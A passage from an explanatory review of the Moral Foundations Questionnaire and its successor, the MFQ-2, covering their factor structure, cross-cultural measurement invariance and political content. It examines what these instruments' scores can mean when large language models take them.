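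In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) accounted for format with a bifactor model, in which each item depends on two factors, here its foundation and its format. Across five samples totaling 464,229 people, this model fitted much better than earlier ones. It also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions, so some published correlations must partly reflect the question format. Wormley and colleagues recommend keeping the relevance items and modeling the difference in format, but they leave open what the two format factors measure.

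### Three factors or seven

Harper and Rhodes settled on three factors: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. A standard check on the number of factors had suggested five, but two were weak, with only two or three items each. In a second sample of 322 people, the three-factor model had a CFI of 0.77. After they removed the items that fitted badly, the CFI rose to 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the original five factors.

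That comparison unfairly favors the three factors. Only 18 of the 39 items were left, and the researchers had chosen them using data from the same 322 people they tested the result on.

The correlations between the foundation scores are better evidence that the items don't measure five separate things. In the second sample, care and fairness correlated at 0.59, and loyalty and authority at 0.73. Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are, so the usual correction is to divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas (0.66 for care and 0.61 for fairness). The corrected correlations are 0.93 for care and fairness, 0.95 for loyalty and authority, and only 0.26 for care and authority. In this sample, the MFQ clearly separated the individualizing foundations from the binding ones but hardly separated the foundations within each group. Shared question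 formats may have raised the two high correlations somewhat.

Zakharin and Bates instead added factors until the model fitted. They built the model on half of their British sample, then tested it on the other half and on four existing datasets. The table shows two of those four datasets, the largest, which came from visitors to a website about morality, and the only non-Western one.

| Factors in the model | Loadings and correlations to adjust | CFI, mostly Western volunteers (7,130) | CFI, Chinese students (452) |
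|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | 40 | 0.813 | 0.607 |
| Adding two question formats | 70 | 0.877 | 0.794 |
| Adding individualizing and binding | 101 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Adding two more foundations | 112 | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Adding a left-right "tilt" | 142 | 0.955 | 0.911 |
| Adding a general factor | 172 | 0.971 | 0.932 |

The tilt factor raises answers about equality and compassion while lowering those about authority, national pride and purity. The general factor raises all answers. It could reflect overall moral concern or just a habit of agreeing with items, and Zakharin and Bates could not tell which.

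In this model, all six care items stayed together in one factor and all six fairness items in another. The items for the binding foundations were grouped differently. Two purity items, on God's approval and chastity, joined an authority item on the roles of men and women to form a factor that Zakharin and Bates named sanctity. The other four purity items concern disgusting, indecent or unnatural acts. Loyalty split into loyalty to country, which included an authority item about a soldier obeying orders, and loyalty to family and one's immediate group.

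The full model has 172 free parameters, over four times as many as the plain five-factor model, and Zakharin and Bates estimated them anew in each dataset. A model that flexible will fit most data better, but the same structure fit best in every dataset, even on an index that penalizes extra parameters. The order of the steps affects how much each one seems to contribute, but adding the new foundations raised the CFI by only 0.018 among the volunteers and 0.036 among the Chinese students. Accounting for question format alone raised it by 0.187 among the students. Most of the five-factor model's misfit therefore has little to do with the number of foundations.

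### Whether the new questionnaire does better

The theory's proponents have largely accepted the criticism of the old questionnaire. Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham, acknowledge that the five-factor model fell well short of the usual thresholds in every validation study they review. They think it is unclear whether the problem is the theory or the questionnaire, which its developers built without input from many cultures. They developed the MFQ-2 to find out.

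In the 19 nations where they tested it, they report a CFI of 0.979 for an exploratory six-factor model, in which every item may load on all six factors. When they let each item load only on its intended factor, as in the tests of the old MFQ, the CFI was 0.896 and the RMSEA 0.052. This fit is better than most results for the full MFQ, but still not good by the CFI.

In the exploratory model, some items load only weakly on the foundation they are meant to measure. The six care items load at 0.64 to 0.74 on care and hardly at all on anything else. Equality depends mainly on three items about equal money or incomes, with loadings above 0.8. Among the loyalty items, the three about one's country load at 0.70 to 0.83, while those about a sports team, one's community and local pride load at 0.10 to 0.37. For purity, two items on chastity and virginity load at 0.84 and 0.79, but the item that compares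 the body to a temple loads at only 0.21 and is more closely related to authority.

Loyalty to country and loyalty to smaller groups still seem to be separate in the MFQ-2. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reports that Zakharin and Bates, in a 2023 study of American and British samples, found support for the questionnaire's new structure, but with loyalty divided into a group factor and a national one.

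The split of fairness into equality and proportionality has held up better. Across the 19 nations, the two correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) found acceptable fit for six factors in three Polish studies with 765 people. Proportionality was the only foundation related to the belief that doctors can save more lives than workers can, while equality and care were both associated with support for the welfare state. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) tested the six factors on 956 people and judged the Spanish version reliable and valid. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published the questions for their German validation study in its supporting information, after a journal had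 accepted the plan but before there were results. The questions include a task for detecting AI agents among the respondents.

Evidence from Ghana gives less support for grouping the foundations into individualizing and binding. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* reanalyzed the answers of 1,049 student teachers, counting care and equality as individualizing and the other four foundations as binding. A model with six factors had a CFI of 0.980, and adding the two groups as higher-order factors gave 0.978. The estimation method, which suits answers on a short scale, tends to produce higher CFIs than the method used to set the usual thresholds. More importantly, the individualizing and binding factors correlated at 0.97, so they were practically the same.

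The six foundations were not very separate either. All except equality, which had a loading of only 0.41, had loadings above 0.90 on their group. Care and loyalty must therefore correlate at about 0.79 or higher (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.9). For these students, the MFQ-2 measured something like one broad moral concern, with equality separate from it.

### Reading a language model's five scores

These results all concern differences between people, and a language model's answers may group differently. But a researcher who calls a model's average a "purity" score relies on the human evidence for the meaning of "purity", so the score cannot mean more than that evidence supports.

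Care is the easiest of the five to interpret, especially on the MFQ-2. The old fairness score is also fairly uniform, since its six items stayed together, but it overlaps so much with care that a difference of a few tenths between the two scores means little. Averaging them into one individualizing score loses little information. On the MFQ-2, it makes sense to score equality and proportionality separately.

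The purity, loyalty and authority scales on the old MFQ each combine items that measure different things. If a language model rates the four purity items on disgusting, indecent and unnatural acts at 3 and the two on God and chastity at 1, its purity mean is 2.33. A model that rates the first four at 1 and the other two at 5 has the same mean, though only the second model's answers suggest a religious outlook. Qwen3-14B's high purity score on the Norwegian MFQ could have arisen either way, and only its ratings on the separate items can show which.

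Missing answers, like those in Shao and colleagues' study, make this worse. If one model skips the items about country and another skips those about family, their loyalty scores measure different things. Researchers can avoid this by reporting loyalty to country and loyalty to smaller groups separately, though each score would then be based on very few items.

The binding score is a mixture too, but in Western samples its 18 items have something in common. The gap between the individualizing and binding scores has another advantage. If a language model rates every item half a point higher in French than in Chinese, all five foundation scores rise by half a point, but the gap stays the same. Gaps would therefore have been safer than separate foundation scores for Aksoy's comparison of languages.

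## Whether scores can be compared across populations

The claim that a language model gives loyalty less weight than people do rests on a comparison of two average scores. That comparison assumes measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. The old MFQ has failed most tests of invariance between groups of people. The MFQ-2 does better, except on purity. Nobody appears to have tested either questionnaire for invariance between people and language models, but researchers who ran such tests on personality questionnaires did not find invariance.

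### Who supplied the early data

Most of the early evidence for the MFQ came from YourMorals.org, a website where unpaid, self-selected visitors fill in questionnaires about morality and get feedback on their answers. In the 2011 validation study, about 80% of the participants were American and 87% were white. All spoke English, and their average education was above a college degree. Western democracies supplied 94.7% of the sample, and the remaining 1,800 or so people came from Latin America, Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia.

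Graham and colleagues nevertheless used these data to compare East and West. Participants from Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than Western participants, and very slightly higher on the other foundations. But someone in Thailand who takes a morality test in English on an American academic website is unlikely to be typical of the country, and Atari and colleagues accept that these participants probably did not represent their regions.

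Better sampling can solve that problem, and the later studies recruited more widely, but sampling cannot help if people in two countries use the questionnaire differently.

### Three levels of invariance

To compare groups, researchers add an intercept to the equation for the answer to each item:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error.

The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose factor value is zero, a point that researchers usually set at the average of one group. Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance:

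- **Configural:** the same items belong to the same factors in every group.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal too. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether purity goes with religiosity more strongly in one country than in another.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal as well. Only then can researchers compare averages.

Two groups can care equally about suffering and still get different care scores. In a hypothetical example, the members of groups A and B all care about suffering to the same degree, 0.5 units above zero, and every care item has a loading of 0.8. In group A every intercept is 3.0, so the expected answer to each item is 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4, and the care score is also 3.4. Group B answers in another language, and the translator has rendered "relevant" with a weaker word that people accept more readily. This raises the intercepts of the three relevance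 items to 4.2 and their expected answers to 4.6, while the expected answers to the three judgment items stay at 3.4. Group B's care score is therefore 4.0, which is 0.6 points higher than group A's.

A test of scalar invariance would detect this. The groups score the same on three items and group B scores 1.2 points higher on the other three, and no single difference in care could produce both results. But if the translation had raised all six items by 0.6, the test would not have detected the problem, because the answers would match those of a group whose care is 0.75 units higher (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). A questionnaire can therefore pass the test even if one group simply gives higher ratings to everything.

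### The old questionnaire

In 2020, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier published a test of the old MFQ using answers to the 20-item form from 8,055 people, recruited in 2012 by universities and colleges in 27 countries. Each country's sample had between 139 and 411 people, who answered in an official language of that country. Iurino and Saucier randomly divided the countries into three sets of nine, each covering almost every world region, so that they could revise the model on one set and check the revision on another.

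In each of the nine countries in the first set, including the United States and Germany, at least one estimated correlation between two foundations was greater than 1, which is impossible. Such an estimate usually means the model has more factors than the answers support. Iurino and Saucier then pooled the nine countries and rotated the factors to match the 2011 results as closely as they could. Even so, only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended foundation.

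They used these loadings to build a new five-factor model that let some items load on several foundations. It ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but not in Canada, Nepal or Tanzania. For those six countries, the CFI was 0.870 when only the pattern of loadings had to match, 0.819 when the loadings had to be equal across countries, and 0.621 when the intercepts had to be equal too. Researchers commonly tolerate a drop of about 0.01 at each step. In the third set, the model ran in two countries and a modified version ran in three.

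The failures include Canada and England, so they are not confined to non-Western countries. The short form may explain some of them. The previous section showed how much question format distorts the MFQ, and 20 items were too few for Iurino and Saucier to correct for it. They also gave the items in a fixed order and had fairly small samples. But the samples cannot be the whole explanation, because a questionnaire about general beliefs, developed by an international team, had the same problem in only two countries in the same survey.

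Intercepts can differ even without translation. Davis, Rice and colleagues (2016) compared Black and white American college students on one foundation at a time. The loadings were equal, but the intercepts were not, so a difference between the two groups' average scores need not reflect a difference in moral concern.

Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) compared Iranians with Americans and found that the MFQ failed at all three levels. They also had difficulty translating some items into Persian, including the one that calls some acts wrong because they are unnatural. Among the Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations another, with no links between the two, whereas all five foundations were closely connected among the Iranians.

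The main evidence on the other side is *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, which compared answers from 30 societies. The five factors appeared in both Western and non-Western societies, but the loadings differed, so the model's stability is only configural. This supports the theory's claim that people in many places share the same foundations, but it does not justify comparing their scores. Atari and colleagues also object that the study sorted all 30 societies into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which can hide differences within each group.

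*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires, advises researchers not to compare average MFQ scores between cultures until someone finds a version with scalar invariance. It describes the MFQ as satisfactory within several countries, including Japan and New Zealand.

### The MFQ-2 in 19 nations

Exact scalar invariance is almost impossible to achieve across 19 nations. Atari and colleagues therefore used the alignment method, which estimates national averages so that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and only a few clearly differ. They accepted a foundation if no more than 25% clearly differed. Each foundation has six items, which gives 114 intercepts across the 19 nations.

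| Foundation | Intercepts that differ | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Correlation with cultural distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 0.16 |
| Equality | 21.9% | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 0.16 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 0.25 |
| Authority | 16.7% | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 0.15 |
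| Purity | 39.5% | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 0.43 |

The loadings matched almost perfectly, a clear improvement on the old MFQ. The intercepts also passed for every foundation except purity. Loyalty only just passed, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (24.6%) differed across populations and one more would have put it over the limit. The worst purity item compares the body to a temple. Purity is also the foundation most strongly related to cultural distance, so the largest cultural difference in the study is on the scale whose averages are least comparable.

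Egypt scored higher than Japan on all six foundations, by 1.23 to 1.76 points. Egyptians may have stronger moral concerns of every kind, or they may use the upper end of the scale more freely, a difference that the alignment method cannot detect. Subtracting each country's individualizing score from its binding score removes any such general tendency. With care and equality counted as individualizing, Egypt's binding score is 0.29 points higher than its individualizing score, while Japan's two scores are equal, so the difference between the countries shrinks from about 1.5 points to 0.3.

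The gap score is also a problem because the two groups of foundations it compares do not exist everywhere. When Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six foundations, they found only one in 16 of the 19 nations. Care and equality separated from the other four in Ireland and New Zealand, while in Peru equality was paired with purity. A gap score can therefore be calculated for any country, but it describes a real division in only a few.

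### Whether invariance is the right standard

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, argue that invariance is rarely the right requirement for research on cultures. Psychologists developed invariance tests to make the selection of students and employees fair, where cultural influences on a score are a nuisance to remove. Researchers who compare cultures want to study those influences.

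The second part of the argument is arithmetic, and *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) had already made a version of it. If almost everyone in a country rejects a statement, the answers cluster at the bottom of the scale and vary too little for factor analysis to work well. The country then fails the invariance test because its people agree with one another.

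Kusano and colleagues demonstrated this with answers from people in 30 countries to eight questions about whether society is fair. Under the alignment method, 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, far more than the 25% limit. Yet the countries' raw averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government, as expected if the answers were meaningful. Adjusting the scores with this method cut their standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened their correlation with both good government and social mobility. Kusano and colleagues conclude that researchers should check national averages against outside facts instead.

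Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, contend that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Fischer, Karl and colleagues agree that researchers can misuse invariance tests, but their main objection is the title of their paper, *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. A correlation of 0.60 across 30 countries leaves room for large errors in any one of them. Indians, for example, rated their society as very fair, although India does poorly on the outside indicators. We cannot tell from the correlation whether they really see it that way or agree readily with survey statements.

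Both sides are partly right about the MFQ-2. The country with the most unusual purity intercepts was Argentina, where all six differed, followed by Chile with four. Their purity averages were 2.60 and 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, not especially close to either end, so answers crowded near the ends of the scale do not explain why purity failed. But purity scores do follow religion as the theory predicts, averaging 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. The 1.7-point difference between Egypt and Ireland is therefore probably largely real, though a difference of 0.3 points could easily come from the wording.

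### Comparing a model with people

Subtracting an average American rating, as Kirgis did, adjusts for how serious each scene is, but not for anything else that raises or lowers a model's rating of that particular scene. For example, a model trained not to criticize politicians may rate the disloyal mayor mildly, and so have a lower intercept for that scene in the equation, however much weight it gives to loyalty.

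The result also depends on which population's average the model is compared with. A model that scored 3.0 on the purity scale of the MFQ-2 would be half a point above the Irish average and 1.2 points below the Egyptian one. Andersen and Dichas compared Norwegians with models answering in Norwegian, so a difference in translation cannot explain their results, though a difference between people and machines still could.

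*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answer scales with few options, before groups can be compared. This is hard to test for a language model because factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, and a model is only one respondent.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treated 100 runs of GPT-4 on a personality questionnaire as 100 respondents. Among people, the item about being inventive loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in the answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6%. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because the answers never varied. This is weak evidence that human and model scores can't be compared, because repeated runs differ mostly by chance, and there is no reason to expect random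 variation to reproduce the structure of human personality.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the same group had also created variation by giving language models different characters to play. No language model's answers acceptably fitted any model of human personality, so the researchers could not test whether loadings and intercepts matched. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) used two other questionnaires and stopped at the same step.

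In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave language models real people's earlier survey answers and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced the five expected groups of items regardless of how much information it received, and the other models mostly did so in part. But no model achieved metric invariance with the human responses on this questionnaire, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. Because the study tested how well models imitate particular people, it doesn't directly show how they answer for themselves.

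The respondents can also be many different models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer et al., 2026) examined 56 models on questionnaires with reverse-scored items. People who agree with the ordinary items tend to disagree with the reversed ones. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that summarizes the study, models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too. This response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. In the equation, it shifts every intercept at once. An invariance test misses such a shift when all the items are scored in the same direction, as they are on the MFQ.

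### Comparing a model's answers in two languages

Aksoy's comparison of eight languages also needs invariance. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models play the same employees and answer workplace questionnaires in both Lithuanian and English. The answers differed between languages by an average of 0.26 points per item on a 1-to-5 scale. The researchers had no human answers in English, so they could not tell whether people would show the same difference.

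Shao and colleagues matched each model's Chinese and English answers item by item, which shows which answers differ by language. But they note that this comparison does not adjust for the underlying trait, as a standard test of whether an item works differently in two languages would. If a model rates a purity item higher in Chinese, the item may work differently in Chinese, or the model's apparent concern with purity may be greater in that language.

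*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) made that adjustment for tests of ability, again with models as the respondents. Once the overall difference between languages was removed, an average of 48% of the items in a set of mathematics problems were significantly easier or harder in ten other languages than in English. Across these problems and a test of general knowledge, the typical change in an item's difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Intercepts for statements about chastity or respect for authority are unlikely to be steadier, because those statements don't even have a right answer that stays the same across languages, as mathematics problems do.

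Without such a test, researchers can still report the ratings themselves. The models in Kirgis's study rated disloyal acts as less wrong than a sample of Americans did, and that holds whether or not the scale is invariant. But concluding that the models value loyalty less requires invariance.

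## Political content in the items and in the scores

Researchers usually take low scores on loyalty, authority and purity as a sign of liberal politics. This has some basis in people, because conservatives score higher on these foundations in most studies. But the size of the difference depends on who answers and on which groups the items bring to mind. A language model may also answer as liberals do for different reasons.

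### How large the difference is

MFT became famous for the finding that American liberals stress care and fairness while conservatives give all five foundations roughly equal weight. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combined 89 samples totaling 33,804 people, added data from 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, and confirmed the basic pattern. The differences among the website's visitors looked inflated, partly because these visitors were more interested in politics.

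*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) did the same for 96,851 people outside the United States and describes the results as quite similar. The table compares them with the correlations for 28,596 people, mostly Americans, that Haidt reported in a 2016 blog post, *Are moral foundations heritable?* A negative number means that liberal or left-wing people score higher. The last column shows roughly where 95% of new samples should fall, based on how much Castilla-Estévez's samples differed.

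| Foundation | Mostly Americans, 2008 | Outside the US, average | Outside the US, expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.43 | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.61 |

Even for authority, which has the strongest average correlation in the third column (0.39), scores share only about 15% of their variation with politics. In some populations, care is unrelated to politics or related in the opposite direction. For every foundation except care, the correlations were also stronger with the 30-item MFQ than with other measures, so some of the difference may come from the questionnaire.

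A more serious exception appears in the course notes *Liberals vs Conservatives*, which quote Kivikangas and colleagues as finding that, in representative samples and among the Black respondents in them, "all associations between moral foundations and political orientation were close to zero". Kivikangas offers a partial explanation in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics resemble each other more, and among Black and Hispanic people with little interest, the two groups did not differ at all. Davis and colleagues, who had found a weaker link between the binding foundations and conservatism among Black Americans, suspected that some items also measure religiosity or racial identity.

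"Liberal" is ambiguous too. According to Kivikangas, the liberal-conservative scale is mostly about social issues and is associated with loyalty, authority and purity, while the left-right scale is mostly about economic issues and is associated with care and fairness. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two scales. Until that disagreement is settled, anyone who claims that a model "leans liberal" should specify whether they mean on social or economic questions.

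### Loyalty to whom

One loyalty item on the MFQ reads "I am proud of my country's history", and another concerns love for one's country. A union organizer who would never cross a picket line but feels no patriotism might rate these two items 0 and the other four loyalty items 4. Her loyalty mean would be 2.67, the same as that of the average politically moderate American. Without the two country items, it would be 4.

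Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, argue that many items have this problem, including some that name no group. They cite a study in which people were asked to name authorities and mostly listed ones with conservative agendas. Someone who rates respect for authority as unimportant may therefore be thinking of police officers and generals.

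To test this, Voelkel and Brandt gave 542 Americans either the original MFQ or a version that added liberals, conservatives or middle-class people to every item. An item about justice, for example, became one about justice for people who are liberal. The table shows how many points a foundation score rose with each step on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative.

| Foundation | Original | Conservatives | Middle-class people | Liberals |
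|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.04* | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.06* |
| Purity | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05* |

*Not distinguishable from zero. For care, the figure was −0.06, and it did not differ reliably between versions.

When the items concerned liberals, liberals scored higher than conservatives on loyalty, and the difference on authority and purity disappeared. When the items concerned middle-class people, conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations. Voelkel and Brandt conclude that both moral differences and group sympathies contribute to the differences in scores. Averaging the liberal and conservative versions, as a rough way to separate the two, leaves a difference of 0.08 for loyalty, about a third of the original figure, and about half of the original figures for authority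 and purity. The loyalty result needs some caution because, as the researchers admit, the reworded items may have measured how much people like the group.

A second experiment used 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are easier to reword in this way. In one vignette, a student calls her professor a fool, and the altered versions described the professor as liberal or conservative. Among the 416 participants, conservatives condemned disloyalty and disrespect more than liberals did in the original scenes, but not reliably more when the scenes involved liberals. On purity, liberals and conservatives differed in every version.

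Ratings of care violations in the original scenes were unrelated to politics, and conservatives rated unfair acts as slightly more wrong than liberals did, probably because the fairness scenes show cheating and not inequality. High care and fairness scores on this instrument are therefore not evidence that a language model holds liberal views.

David Ciuk reported a similar experiment in 2018. Zakharin and Bates say he added cues about parties and groups to MFQ items and found that people's answers followed their partisan side. They say this supports the view that ideology shapes foundation scores. The experiment does show that a political cue can immediately change an answer, but people could still have acquired their politics partly because of their moral concerns.

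### Whether morality or politics comes first

Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and others tested the causal claim directly in a 2017 paper. They reasoned that if moral foundations produce ideology, the foundations should be stable and at least partly heritable, and changes in them should predict later changes in political attitudes. They surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010, and found little support for any of these predictions. In 2019, Hatemi, Smith and Charles Crabtree analyzed further samples and concluded that MFQ scores reflect political attitudes and do not cause them.

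Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the 2017 paper and objected to its measurements. The first survey had only two items per foundation, and three of the ten items were so poor that he and his colleagues had left them out of the MFQ. The researchers measured ideology with 23 items, so it would look more stable than the foundations whether or not it was.

The usual correction for unreliable scores can roughly estimate the size of this problem. In Haidt's data, the average alpha was 0.53 for the two-item scales and 0.71 for the 20-item MFQ used in the second survey. Even if nobody's moral concerns had changed in two years, scores from the two surveys would correlate at only about √(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61.

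Smith and colleagues defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the longer ones. But the longer scales contained the same items, and Haidt got a correlation of 0.74 from columns of random digits arranged the same way. His objection to the first survey is convincing, but it does not refute the 2019 paper, which did not rely only on those twins.

Unreliable scores also hide heritability. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people, so a simple estimate of heritability is

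*h*² = 2 (*r* identical − *r* fraternal),

where each *r* is the correlation between twins of that kind. Suppose the correlations are 0.50 and 0.30, which gives a heritability of 0.40. If half of the variation in the measured scores is noise, the correlations fall to 0.25 and 0.15 and the estimate to 0.20.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) later ran two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. The first found significant heritability for two broad factors, individualizing and binding. It supported the predictions that moral concerns are heritable and cluster in these two groups, but not the prediction that each of the five foundations is genetically distinct. *Are moral intuitions heritable?* (2020) found that answers to moral dilemmas are heritable, so the choice of measure matters.

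However, heritability cannot settle which comes first. Haidt and his critics agree that political identity is also partly heritable, and the same inherited dispositions could influence both politics and MFQ scores.

Other psychologists have proposed what those dispositions might be. In 2014 Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi linked conservatives' higher binding scores to authoritarianism, roughly a preference for obedience and conformity, and liberals' higher care and fairness scores to a weaker social dominance orientation, or less willingness to accept some groups ranking above others. These two traits statistically accounted for the political differences. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) had found the same pairing of traits and foundations. In *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (2020), Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi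 and colleagues traced the foundations to more basic motives, empathy and the need for certainty. A rival theory explains the political differences by liberals' and conservatives' different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm.

Measures of authoritarianism and of the authority foundation both include questions about obedience, so the explanation from authoritarianism is less independent than it seems. Two measures that overlap in content will account for each other statistically, whichever is more basic.

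If ideology shapes the scores, a low binding score is better evidence of a person's politics but weaker evidence of anything underlying those politics. A researcher could then use the MFQ as an indirect political survey, but not to explain political views.

### What the theorists conceded and changed

Haidt thinks a person's moral concerns can change without altering their politics. Someone may come to value authority more after having children and still vote as before, because ideology is also a social identity. But he concedes that many MFQ items record attitudes built on the foundations, and writes that "such items do not measure the foundations themselves."

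The MFQ-2 removed only some of the political content. Liberals can endorse its loyalty items about a sports team or community as easily as conservatives can. But the loyalty factor depends mostly on the three items about one's country, so a low loyalty score still mainly reflects weak attachment to one's country.

Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality made economic politics easier to see in the scores. Atari and colleagues accepted the criticism that the theory had ignored inequality in society, and agreeing with their new items about equal incomes is close to taking a political position. The study plan for *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* groups proportionality with the binding foundations and predicts a correlation of at least 0.15 between conservatism and proportionality scores. A model that scores high on care, equality and proportionality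 but low on the other foundations has no obvious place on a scale from liberal to conservative.

### Whether low binding scores make a model liberal

Moderate Americans score lower on the binding foundations than on care and fairness. The Norwegians in the sample that Andersen and Dichas used do too, with a gap of 0.94 points per item. A model therefore looks liberal only if it scores lower on the binding foundations than moderates do.

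Even then the inference is uncertain. If authority scores and political positions follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, a person whose authority score is one standard deviation below average will be to the left of the average with probability Φ(*r*/√(1 − *r*²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the correlation of 0.39 from outside the United States, the probability is 66%. With Haidt's 0.55, it is 74%, and with a correlation of zero, as in the representative samples, it is 50%. Combining several foundations would help somewhat. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a sample in which 38% of the people scored high on care and fairness and low on the other three foundations. This group was the most likely to identify as liberal, but not all of its members did.

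These probabilities hold for people. For a language model, there are at least three other explanations of low binding scores.

Purity scores may be low because the model professes no religion. *Religious moral righteousness over care* estimates that the correlation between religiosity and purity in new studies of people should fall between 0.25 and 0.70, and finds this link at least as strong as the one between politics and purity. Loyalty scores may be low because a model has no country whose history it could be proud of, and because its developer sells it in many countries.

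The third possibility is honesty training. The mayor who says that the neighboring town is better and the student who calls her professor a fool are both stating an opinion. A model trained to value frankness might rate both acts as only mildly wrong, whatever its politics. This is speculation, but Voelkel and Brandt's method could test it. If the training explains the mild ratings, the student's remark should get the same rating whether the professor is liberal or conservative. If the reason is political, the model should rate the remark as worse when the professor is liberal. If the reason is that the model has no country, it should give mild ratings to the items about patriotism but not to those about family.

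All this weakens the case that Kirgis's results show a liberal lean. The models' high ratings for care and fairness violations came from the vignettes, on which Voelkel and Brandt found no such liberal pattern in people. That case therefore depends on the models' low ratings for loyalty, authority and purity.

Direct political questions provide some independent support. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions place respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but nine were small open-weight models, and none came from Anthropic, Google or xAI. When the prompt had them reject utilitarian judgments, most scored as economically left and socially libertarian. When it had them endorse such judgments,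 only one model crossed the midpoint of the economic axis and only two crossed the midpoint of the social axis. This suggests a fairly steady lean on both economic and social questions.

The test is not fully independent of the MFQ, though. Both ask for agreement with general statements, and some of the test's statements concern religion and personal morality, which the MFQ's purity items also cover.

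Yuan and colleagues also made the models agree or disagree with all the MFQ items for one foundation before taking the political test. On a scale from −10 to 10, agreeing with the authority items instead of rejecting them moved the models an average of 6.8 points toward the authoritarian end. The shift was 5.4 points for loyalty and 4.8 for purity. Agreeing with the care items moved the models 5.8 points to the economic left. Yuan and colleagues regard this as evidence that moral values causally affect a model's political position.

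A simpler reading is that the models have learned which moral and political opinions go together in people. The shift for authority was larger, at 7.5 points, when the prompt asked the models to predict the answers of a person with those moral views. It was 9.1 points when the prompt left out the questionnaire items and just told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected authority. The experiment shows that a prompt about morality can change a model's political answers, but not that a model with a low loyalty score and no such prompt is liberal. To test that, researchers would have to give many models both tests without assigning them values, and check whether those with the lowest binding scores are also the furthest left.

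## Whether perceived harm explains all the foundations

According to the theory of dyadic morality, people condemn flag burning, disrespect and incest because they perceive a victim, just as they do with assault. If so, foundation scores need a different interpretation. A language model might score low on loyalty because it identifies fewer victims than people do, even if it values loyalty as much. Experiments show that perceived harm plays a part in many kinds of moral judgment, including some that MFT assigns to purity, but they don't show that it explains all of them.

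### An agent, an act and a victim

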